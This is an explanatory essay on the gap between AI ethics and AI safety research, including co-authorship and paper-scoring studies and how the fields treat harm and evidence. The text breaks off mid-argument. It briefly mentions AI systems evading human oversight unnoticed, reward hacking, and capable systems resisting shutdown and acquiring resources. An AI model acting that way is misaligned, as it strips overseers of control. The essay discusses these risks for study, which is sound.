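# Why bridging efforts between AI ethics and AI safety produced little lasting collaboration

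## What are AI ethics and AI safety, and what were the bridging efforts meant to achieve?

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics work on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions for which nobody is accountable. People in AI safety try to prevent AI systems from failing, helping malicious users or escaping human control, and they worry most about catastrophic outcomes. The worst of these, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, are called existential risks. Since about 2018, scholars and organisers have repeatedly tried to connect the two fields, an effort they usually call bridging, but most researchers in either field still ignore the other.

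An outsider could easily think "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mean the same thing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did until 2022, when he joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) repeats the remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and considers it exaggerated, but truer than one might wish.

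### Where the two fields come from

AI safety grew out of speculation about machines far more intelligent than people. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of machines that would improve themselves until they surpassed human intelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the present field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that people must work out how to give such a machine acceptable goals before they build it. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned these fears into an engineering agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant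 to measure. Another was scalable oversight, which means supervising work too large or difficult for people to check directly. Much of the moral argument came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good. They reason that extinction would also prevent future generations from ever living, so even a small chance of it matters a great deal.

Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference entirely their own. Much of their newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, so for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to assemble the field's literature from an existing collection of papers and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The field's questions include whether an AI agent could tamper with its reward signal, and whether the reasoning a language model writes out is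 the reasoning that led to its answer. In a typical study, published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Mary Phuong and colleagues evaluated advanced models for stealth (the ability to get around human oversight unnoticed) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). Such a study is worth doing even if nobody has been harmed, because these abilities would be dangerous in a model with bad aims and the researchers want to detect them early.

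AI ethics is rooted more in the humanities and social sciences, specifically critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies (the study of how societies and their technologies shape each other). Its two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the vocabulary of the ethics and safety literatures, they found racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions only in the ethics literature. The organisers of AIES 2026 also invited work on refusing AI systems and on their environmental impact, according to the call for papers that the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc posted.

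The field's best-known case involves harm that had already happened to particular people. In 2016, ProPublica reporters described racial bias in software that scores people in the American criminal justice system. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, uses this as his example of what the field cares about, and says the software's errors meant harsher sentences for African-Americans.

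Roytburg and Miller also describe how the two fields diagnose problems differently. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its past decisions and the model rejects women. A safety researcher will tend to look for a badly specified objective. The company wanted good employees but trained the model to find people who resembled earlier ones. An ethics researcher will tend to ask why the earlier employees were men, who had a say in adopting the model, and whether the company should be using it at all. Both diagnoses can be correct, but they lead to different fixes.

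The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are loose. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to both. They argue that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, so "ethics" cannot belong to one side, and that bias is a safety issue for someone the police wrongly pursue because of a biased system. They add that people combine views on open release of models, the power of AI companies and the pace of progress in ways that fit neither camp's stereotype. Häggström teaches and sits on committees in AI ethics but places his own intellectual contributions mostly in AI safety. Many others fit neither field, or have never had a reason to choose.

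### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

For some years, people usually distinguished the fields by saying that AI ethics dealt with "near-term" issues and AI safety with "long-term" ones. Baum called the two factions presentists and futurists. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) identified four questions within this vocabulary.

All four questions are matters of degree. Two concern time. *Capabilities* is whether a researcher studies today's AI systems or much more advanced ones, and *impacts* is whether she studies immediate effects on society or effects far into the future. The other two have more to do with motives. *Certainty* is whether she prefers problems she already understands fairly well or accepts a good deal of speculation, and *extremity* is whether she takes on effects of any size or gives priority to very large ones.

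Writers moved between these meanings without marking the change. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. This confusion affected a 2016 debate in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey of experts who did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now, which the exchange about dates did not settle.

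The two-way split also causes whole subjects to be overlooked. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could become irreversible inequality. Research on this question concerns near-term capabilities and long-term impacts; it is also speculative, and the stakes may be very high. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* calls for work on the effects of AI five to fifteen years ahead, which are also neglected. These effects are close enough to ground in current research and distant enough that people can still change them.

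In 2020 the most ambitious estimate of when AI would transform civilisation, by the analyst Ajeya Cotra, had a median three decades away. By 2024, Häggström writes, many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years, and calling something "long-term" when leading experts expect it within the decade only invites confusion. He proposes dropping the term. "Near-term" has a similar problem, since Bristow and colleagues expect bias and discrimination to persist for the foreseeable future. The shrinking forecasts also provide a rough test of the old view that the fields were quarrelling about distance in time. If they were, the quarrel should have eased as the dates drew closer, but it intensified, above all after the open letters on AI risk in the spring of 2023.

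### What the bridgers thought was in the way

The first bridging efforts were papers, and most of them treated the split as a misunderstanding. Baum wanted the factions to spend less energy on debating each other. He thought they had reached a shared interest in AI's impacts by different routes. Futurists started with a kind of impact and turned to AI because of it, while presentists started with existing AI and turned to its impacts. People in both factions who care about society could therefore work together, and their remaining opponents would be colleagues who build AI only for its intellectual interest. He suggested joint projects on the social norms of AI researchers, on techniques for making any AI more beneficial, and on policy. But he concedes that someone who ranks problems by their effect on the whole human future may consider present racial bias a minor matter, and better communication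 will not remove that conflict of values.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect a mistake and argued that each side overlooked what it could gain from the other. People concerned with the long run should attend to present issues, because policies and research directions chosen now could shape long-run outcomes, and people concerned with present issues could use the forecasting done by those focused on the long run. Prunkl and Whittlestone put more of the blame on language, and hoped that researchers who stated their assumptions would find new partners and neglected topics. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, wanted political influence. They feared that policymakers would come to treat a divided community as a set of interest groups, and proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which the two sides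 cooperate on particular policies without settling their deeper disputes.

These proposals came largely from institutions that ethics researchers associated with safety. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Prunkl at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Maas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their affiliations do not make their arguments wrong, but an ethics researcher who thought existential risk was a distraction had some reason to read the proposals as requests to pay attention to it.

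Joint workshops are based on another assumption, that the fields stay apart because their members seldom meet. Bristow and colleagues give this some support. They say that the two communities have different norms and in many cases have had no substantive contact, so they tend to talk past each other. At the second IASEAI conference, in Paris in February 2026, researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) helped to organise a workshop to strengthen interdisciplinary collaboration on safe AI. A workshop can introduce people to each other, but it cannot give them a reason to keep working together, and the people most hostile to collaboration are the least likely to attend.

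The later associations address the separation between the two fields' conferences, departments and funding, and the main example is IASEAI. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined IASEAI, a steering committee under Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, the association became a legal nonprofit that November, and it now has more than 2,000 members. Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell, both well known in AI ethics, sit on one of its committees, and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate. Roytburg and Miller praise the association as a first act of unification, but note that its call for papers, like others, still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides.

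### What would count as lasting collaboration

Bridging can therefore mean different things, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three kinds. Bridging communities means connecting people and institutions, as workshops and associations do. Bridging worldviews means working on the moral and political values beneath each field's priorities. Bridging research problems means finding questions that need both fields' knowledge, whether or not the researchers agree with each other's philosophy. They argue only for bridging problems. They leave open whether the other two are feasible or desirable, since a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry, but they expect work on joint problems to bring the communities closer over time.

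They also offer two scores for telling real joint work from courtesy. One rates how far a paper's authors engage with the other field, and the other rates how far they integrate the two fields.

| Score | Engagement | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the other field | Work wholly within one field's framing, or an attempt to discredit the other |
| 2 | A passing mention or citation | Topics or techniques from both, in passing or purely as method |
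| 3 | Discussion of the other field's positions, or of the tension as a major thread | An explicit argument that the two fields' concerns connect |
| 4 | The other field's positions, or the relationship, as the central topic | A joint framing, method or proposal that serves both |

Scores below 3 count as low. A polite citation scores only 2 for engagement. A fierce attack on the other field can score 4 for engagement but 1 for integration, so engagement alone is a poor sign of cooperation.

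The scores measure the depth of a single paper, and even a deep paper may lead to no further work. To count as lasting, collaboration must also produce joint papers, programmes, institutions or practices that continue after the event or grant that began them. A panel on which each side states its priorities in turn fails this test because it produces no joint work, and a co-written paper fails if nothing follows it. A working method passes if people in both fields keep using it, even if they no longer think of it as a bridge.

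IASEAI shows why both conditions matter. Its 2026 proceedings contain both the study of stealth in AI models and a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. The two studies share a venue, but each could have appeared in its own field's usual outlets. In its favour, the association has met annually and kept growing, but it also has a generous funder. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, recommended grants of $1.85 million (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and $1.95 million (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). Nobody can yet know whether the association would survive without such support.

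The candidate explanations for why so little passes this test lead to different predictions. If misunderstanding was the obstacle, as the early bridgers thought, joint work should have grown once they had cleared up the vocabulary. If the fields disagree about what counts as harm and as evidence, their members should disagree even about a system whose behaviour they describe identically, and should cooperate most easily on harms that are already documented and could get much worse. If they use shared words such as "robustness", a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change, for different research problems, joint papers should appear only where one method serves both purposes. Häggström gives most weight to competition for attention and resources. If money and careers explain the pattern, cooperation should follow the funders and end when they leave. If identity and status explain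 it, people should judge claims by who makes them and avoid the other field even where problems and funding coincide; Bristow and colleagues warn of this kind of sorting into camps. If the politics of 2023 are to blame, ties should have been closer before that spring than after it. And if the separation is ordinary specialisation, other neighbouring fields should be about as far apart.

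## How little do the two fields collaborate, and is that unusual?

Two recent studies found the fields far apart. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how far individual papers address the other field's concerns. But some of the headline numbers sound more dramatic than the data behind them, and neither team measured another pair of fields for comparison.

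### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with all 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four were general AI and machine-learning conferences, and five were on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The other three were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. To find the relevant papers, they drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". In a test on 225 papers, the safety list picked out 41% of the papers that did not belong, and the ethics list 56%. So they had a language model read the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that matched and keep only those mainly about AI ethics or AI safety. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

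Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed, depending on whether it matched only safety keywords, only ethics keywords or both. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together. They then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left a network of 4,564 authors. Of these, 27.0% were pure safety, 22.0% pure ethics and 51.0% mixed.

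Half of the regular authors had used both fields' vocabulary, which is surprising for two supposedly isolated fields. Some of this overlap is noise, because the safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher who mentions a test can be counted as mixed. But only 9.5% of the papers matched both lists, so many of the mixed authors probably used each field's vocabulary in separate papers.

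The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations join two people from the same field, a share called homophily. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

### What the 83.1% leaves out

That reading is hard to reconcile with a network in which half the authors are mixed. The paper's other figures help explain this mismatch. Safety researchers have 73.5% of their ties with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers have 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. Oddly, the overall share of same-field ties is higher than both.

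The figures are consistent if every tie in the calculation joins two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each. The 26.5% of safety researchers' ties that fall outside safety are then all with ethics researchers, so there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety for every cross-field tie. Likewise, there are 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 ties within ethics. That makes 4.92 same-field ties for each cross-field tie, or 4.92/5.92 = 83.1% of all ties. The overall share is higher than either field's own share because a cross-field tie counts in both fields' shares but only once in the total. The same formula reproduces all the paper's other homophily figures to within rounding.

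This calculation has no separate group for mixed authors, and the simplest explanation is that Roytburg and Miller left them out. If authors paired up at random, about 76% of ties would involve at least one mixed author, so the 83.1% figure may cover only a minority of actual collaborations.

Under the paper's labelling rules, however, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper's keywords would count towards both their labels and make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have used a looser rule at this step, perhaps assigning each mixed author to the field that supplied most of their keywords, but they do not describe one. Whatever rule they used, the headline figure does not show that half of the network works across the two fields.

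The remaining separation is large. With 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, random pairing would make about 51% of ties same-field (0.551² + 0.449²), but the observed share is 83%. Ties between the fields make up the other 17%, about a third of the 49% expected by chance.

Even this comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Researchers usually test for homophily by keeping the network fixed and shuffling people's labels, as in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of race and gender among computer science co-authors. A person's race doesn't depend on whom they write with, but Roytburg and Miller took their labels from the papers, and any two co-authors share at least one paper. Their labels will therefore tend to match even if they chose each other regardless of field, and the effect is strong for someone with only two papers.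 Shuffling removes this built-in similarity, so 51% is too low a benchmark. A fairer test would compare each pair of co-authors using labels based only on the papers they wrote without each other.

### Does contact depend on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate researchers in the two fields. One step leads from an author to a co-author, and two steps lead to a co-author's co-author. Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-field pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. The full results, in an appendix, are less clear-cut.

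| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a random safety researcher than another ethics researcher, because ethics is a more scattered field than safety. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average same-field pair is one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The 21.5% benchmark is also a little high, because shuffling gives "safety" and "ethics" labels to mixed authors, who are better connected. The average across all pairs of specialists at five steps is about 18.6%, so more than half of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% has nothing to do with the division between the fields.

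They also claim that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that 58.0% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. But when the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, making the groups arbitrary, 52.9% of the chains still pass through the top 1%. Most chains between any two groups in this network go through the same few people, much as most journeys between small airports go through a hub. The real figure is reliably higher than the shuffled one, but only by about five percentage points.

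To test the network's fragility, they deleted the best-connected authors and measured again. After 100 deletions, the share carried by the top 1% fell to zero, which they take as evidence that the exchange between the fields is tenuous. But it also fell to zero in the shuffled network and in networks with randomly rewired ties. It probably had to, because if the top 1% is about 46 people, deleting the top 100 removes all of them.

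The top 5% of authors provide a better test, because some of them remain in the network after the deletions. With 200 authors deleted, their share of the chains fell from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired ties. The real network was no more fragile than the artificial ones. The homophily figures support Roytburg and Miller better. When they deleted 400 authors, nearly 9% of the network, homophily rose to 90.7% and cross-field ties fell from 17% of the total to 9%, so the best-connected authors link the fields more than others do.

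A single field can also depend on a few go-betweens. For *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science doctoral students mapped the network of people who wrote 200 AI safety papers. Fewer than 10% of these people had several affiliations, but those who did made up more than 60% of the most central quarter of the network. The students chose the papers by hand, partly from expert reading lists, so the map shows an accepted canon rather than the whole field. Still, they concluded that AI safety looks less like a unified field than a "trading zone" between universities, companies and nonprofits.

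Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, blog posts and company reports from their sample. FAccT and AIES supplied a fifth of the papers, and safety has no dedicated conference comparable to them. The safety authors in the network are therefore largely people who publish at mainstream AI conferences, and some may not consider themselves part of AI safety. Researchers at independent safety organisations probably have weaker ties to FAccT, so the study could understate the distance between the two communities, although its headline finding overstates the distance between the authors it sampled.

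### How papers treat the other field

Co-authorship also cannot show whether people read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model rate each one on two scales, engagement and integration. High and low scores on the two scales give four modes. In *radical confrontation*, authors discuss the other field seriously but reject its framing. In *critical bridging*, they discuss it and combine its concerns with their own. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, they place the two fields' concerns side by side without examining the other field's positions, and in *disengagement*, they do neither.

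| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers are disengaged. (The table omits 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.) Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mention AI ethics. The mentions that do occur are usually superficial.

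The few remaining papers differ by field. An ethics paper is more than four times as likely as a safety paper to confront the other field. One ethics paper argues that worries about losing control of AI assume the systems work better than deployed ones often do. Safety researchers are more likely to bring in the other field, but most often through coexistence, which requires little of them because they can add fairness to a list of risks without considering what ethics researchers think about the other risks. These differences are statistically significant, though the counts are small, with 26 confrontational papers from ethics and six from safety.

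The scores are uncertain. To check the language model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 random disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. At first, kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasons and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

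The check was also much more thorough for the rare modes than for disengagement. If just 2% of the papers that the model classed as disengaged belonged elsewhere, about 67 papers would be misclassified, more than the 59 classed as critical bridging. A random sample of 100 is too small to rule this out, so those 59 papers can't be compared with the 72 coexisting ones with much confidence. The main finding is more reliable, because the model would have to be wrong about hundreds of papers before disengagement fell below 90%.

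The meaning of that finding is less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal to engage, but they measure it by low scores. A researcher who finds a faster way to trace computations inside a neural network may leave discrimination out of the paper because it has no bearing on the result. The scores don't distinguish this researcher from one who thinks AI ethics is worthless.

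### Is this ordinary specialisation?

Most researchers ignore most neighbouring fields, so some separation between AI ethics and AI safety needs no special explanation. It would be unusual only if the two collaborated less than other pairs of fields with as much in common.

The closest parallel is the divide between research on adapting to climate change and research on reducing disaster risk. Both concern people's vulnerability to floods, storms and droughts, but they developed separately and fall under different United Nations bodies. Giupponi and Biscaro (2015), in *Vulnerabilities*, searched for papers on vulnerability in each field and found about 3,600, of which only 155 appeared in both searches. Among authors with more than one paper, the share who had published in only one field fell from 88% in the 1990s to 80% in 2013–14.

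AI ethics and AI safety look closer together by the same measure, since only 49% of Roytburg and Miller's repeat authors are pure. But the methods differ too much for a direct comparison, because two lists of more than a hundred keywords each will classify many more people as "mixed" than two short database searches will. The climate case does show that researchers in fields with a common subject can remain largely separate for decades without a public feud.

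This case also shows how such fields can draw closer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, brought people from both fields together to write a special report on extreme events. They agreed on a definition of vulnerability, which the IPCC adopted in its next full assessment. However, most of these authors already belonged to a well-connected group with past collaborations, so the report may have used existing ties more than it created new ones. The fields also remain partly separate. PreventionWeb's *Unifying climate and disaster risk management*, which makes proposals for a UN work programme for 2026–27, still describes "persistent silos".

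Within AI, natural language processing has moved away from linguistics. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers and found that 81.8% went to computer science and only 7.6% to linguistics. Their diversity index, the probability that two citations chosen at random go to different fields, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. A third of the papers Roytburg and Miller analysed come from natural language processing conferences, so many people in their network belong to a research culture that seldom cites other fields. But Wahle and colleagues also found that most other fields had not narrowed in this way, so the example shows that insularity is common around AI, not that it is the norm in science.

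The proportion of mixed authors in AI ethics and safety is not obviously low compared with physics. *Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019) found that 63% of 135,877 physicists with at least five papers worked in two or more of the discipline's nine subfields. That is somewhat more than the 51% share of mixed authors in AI ethics and safety, but the physicists had more subfields to choose from and more papers in which to work outside their main one. Specialisation also varied greatly within physics: 42% of condensed-matter physicists worked only in that subfield, compared with fewer than 1% of those in interdisciplinary physics.

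The physicists' careers also suggest how fields can stay separate without hostility. On average, 82% of them wrote their first paper in a subfield with someone who had already published there. If people move between AI ethics and AI safety in the same way, a newcomer needs a willing co-author from the other field. When there are few such co-authors, few people will cross over and become co-authors for those who follow.

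Rapid growth can have a similar effect. In *The Superiority of Economists*, Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015) show that economics is relatively insular among the social sciences. They also observe that the social sciences grew quickly after the Second World War and became so specialised that people lost sight of their common origins. AI ethics and AI safety have been growing much faster, with the number of papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample rising from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Few people can now keep up with both literatures. But the two fields began separately and had little common heritage, so growth can explain only why they have stayed apart.

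A field with mixed origins isn't always divided. In *Twenty Years of Network Science*, Molontay and Nagy (2020) mapped 56,646 authors from many disciplines who study networks of all kinds, and they call this community "diverse but not divided". But network scientists had the advantage of sharing an object of study and a set of founding papers. Whether AI ethics and AI safety have anything comparable depends on whether their research problems are really the same.

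Ordinary specialisation could therefore explain much of the disengagement, but it explains the confrontation less well. Specialists who have no use for a neighbouring field usually leave it alone, whereas a small number of ethics researchers have written papers against the whole framing of AI safety. None of the studies of other fields counted such attacks, so it is impossible to say how unusual the 1.48% figure is. The papers do suggest that some of the distance between the two fields is deliberate.

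### Would it matter if they stayed separate?

Some scholars think a degree of separation is healthy. Giupponi and Biscaro recall that the geographer Neil Adger wrote in 2006 that the variety of methods in vulnerability research was an advantage rather than a problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a similar case for AI. Researchers who work independently, with different methods and assumptions, are less likely to share the same blind spots. An auditor who studies how a welfare office uses an algorithm will notice things that someone testing the model in a laboratory cannot, and vice versa. If both had to agree on a joint framework first, each might drop the questions that the other found strange.

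The reply is that variety only helps if researchers learn about each other's results. In ecology, for example, Menge (2009), in *Do terrestrial ecologists ignore aquatic literature?*, reports that ecologists who work on land cite aquatic research much less often than aquatic ecologists cite research on land, even allowing for the larger number of papers about land. Yet some of the most important ideas in land ecology came from aquatic research. One is keystone predation, in which a single predator keeps a whole community of species in balance. Aquatic ecologists also took ideas from land ecology, such as island biogeography, which relates the number of species in a place to its size and isolation. The two groups gained a great deal from working in different settings, but only because some researchers read the other group's work.

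When nobody connects two groups of researchers, they can go on disagreeing without noticing that they are looking at different evidence. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examines a long dispute about whether low-fat diets help people with heart disease, in which the two sides mostly cited different research. An earlier study of the argument over salt similarly found two nearly separate literatures, one on each side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety may also reinvent each other's methods, or leave a problem alone because each group assumes it belongs to the other.

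Both sides of this argument can accept that most researchers will never write a paper with someone from the other field. Those who favor separation cannot easily justify the lack of reading between the fields. A researcher can cite a useful result from the other field without sharing its philosophy or taking time away from her own work, yet most papers in both fields do not mention the other even in passing.

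## Do the two fields disagree about what counts as harm and as evidence?

People in each field may ignore the other's results because they doubt those results matter. An ethics researcher may see a forecast of catastrophe as speculation, while a safety researcher may see an audit of a hiring tool as sound work on a small problem. These reactions involve two separate disagreements, one about which harms matter most and one about how to show that a harm is real or likely. Someone could believe that extinction would be the worst harm and still find the arguments for expecting it weak.

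### Injustice and expected loss

In AI ethics, the typical harm is an injustice that an institution does to identifiable people, who are often already badly off. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with several examples. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Davone Jackson spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter because a tenant-screening tool had given him a false arrest record. Beyond the suffering this caused, organisations with power over these men treated them unfairly, and the men had no quick way to put it right.

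People in AI safety more often think of harm as an expected loss. They multiply how bad an outcome would be by its probability and add up the result for everyone affected, sometimes including people not yet born. The total does not depend on who suffers or who causes the suffering.

Bristow and colleagues connect these habits to older positions in moral philosophy. They describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, because it aims to protect the interests of as many people as possible, and the ethics agenda as prioritarian or egalitarian. Prioritarians think that helping people matters more the worse off they are, and egalitarians think that inequality is bad in itself. The two agendas only tend toward these positions.

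Each theory handles some harms poorly. Adding up expected losses hides how they are distributed, so a thousand errors spread across a whole population count the same as a thousand errors that all fall on Black women. A theory of injustice does not easily account for harms that have no victim yet and no obvious culprit. For example, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, imagine researchers who work independently and do nothing reckless, but whose results become dangerous in combination.

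### Audits, records and forecasts

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit in AI ethics, shows what the field regards as good evidence. It tested three commercial systems that classify people as male or female from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of test images and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For comparison, the researchers note on MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page that a coin toss would be wrong half the time.

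An overall accuracy figure would have hidden most of this. In one of the older image sets, darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the subjects, so an error rate of 34.7% among them would have added 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. The audit is also persuasive because other people can repeat it and because it identifies the companies' products and the group they fail.

But "Gender Shades" measured errors in a test, not injuries. Buolamwini and Gebru still had to argue that mistakes in facial analysis could lead the police to accuse the wrong person. Four years later, Raji and colleagues could point to Robert Williams, whom police had arrested because of a false facial recognition match. AI ethics therefore also involves anticipated risks, although getting from the measurement to the harm takes much less inference than in most arguments about extinction.

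Incident records start from the harm instead. Raji and colleagues took a database of over 800 cases, compiled with the help of journalists, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had failed and caused the reported harm. They sorted these into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product could do. Such a collection proves that failures happen and shows how varied they are, but not how common they are, because nobody counted the uses that went well or the failures that no journalist heard about.

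Safety researchers depend more on argument because nobody can audit a catastrophe that has not happened. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual argument. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. Whatever its goal, a capable system would have reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal (this is known as instrumental convergence). If the system could also improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence, people might discover the mistake in its goals too late to correct it. The argument could fail at any step, and the later steps concern machines that nobody has been able to study.

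Forecasts put numbers on such arguments, usually based on expert opinion. Capability tests and experiments provide more direct evidence. In a 2022 experiment that Swoboda and colleagues cite, scientists repurposed an AI system for designing medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The experiment harmed nobody, but it showed that the ability already existed.

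According to Bristow and colleagues, critics on the ethics side complain that safety advocates assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, while safety advocates complain that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. Both complaints assume that the burden of proof lies with the other side. Where it should lie depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A false alarm wastes money and attention that could have helped people like Russell, whereas failing to foresee a real extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

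### Ten thousand people and one chance in 800,000

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two ways of thinking are. Suppose an algorithm like MIDAS wrongs 10,000 people every year, and compare this with a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The two are equal by headcount if the yearly probability of the catastrophe, *p*, satisfies

*p* × 8,000,000,000 = 10,000

which gives *p* = 1/800,000. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher must, on this measure, consider the catastrophe the bigger problem. At 1% a year, the expected toll would be 80 million people, or 8,000 times the documented harm.

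This calculation leaves out future generations. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, would make the break-even point much lower. Adding another trillion people would bring it to about 1 in 100 million. But the comparison favours prioritising catastrophic risk at quite small probabilities even if only living people count, so it does not depend on longtermism. The calculation also treats a false accusation as equal to a death. If a death is 100 times worse, the break-even point for living people alone drops to 1 in 80 million.

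The sum is less useful for choosing between projects, because it compares the sizes of the two problems and not how much each project would achieve. If a campaign could stop all 10,000 false accusations, a safety project of the same cost would have to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 800,000 to match it. A court or legislature can order an agency to switch off an algorithm and then check that the accusations have stopped, but no one can measure such a small change in the risk of extinction. Even a strict utilitarian might therefore choose the campaign.

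### Why ethics scholars reject the sum

Many people in AI ethics would object before reaching that stage. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, deny that anyone has a defensible probability to put into the formula. Expected-value calculations, they argue, ideally use frequencies observed over repeated trials, such as coin tosses. The probabilities attached to advanced AI are personal judgements about something unprecedented, and writing them as numbers gives them a precision they don't have. In the example above, those judgements settle the whole question:

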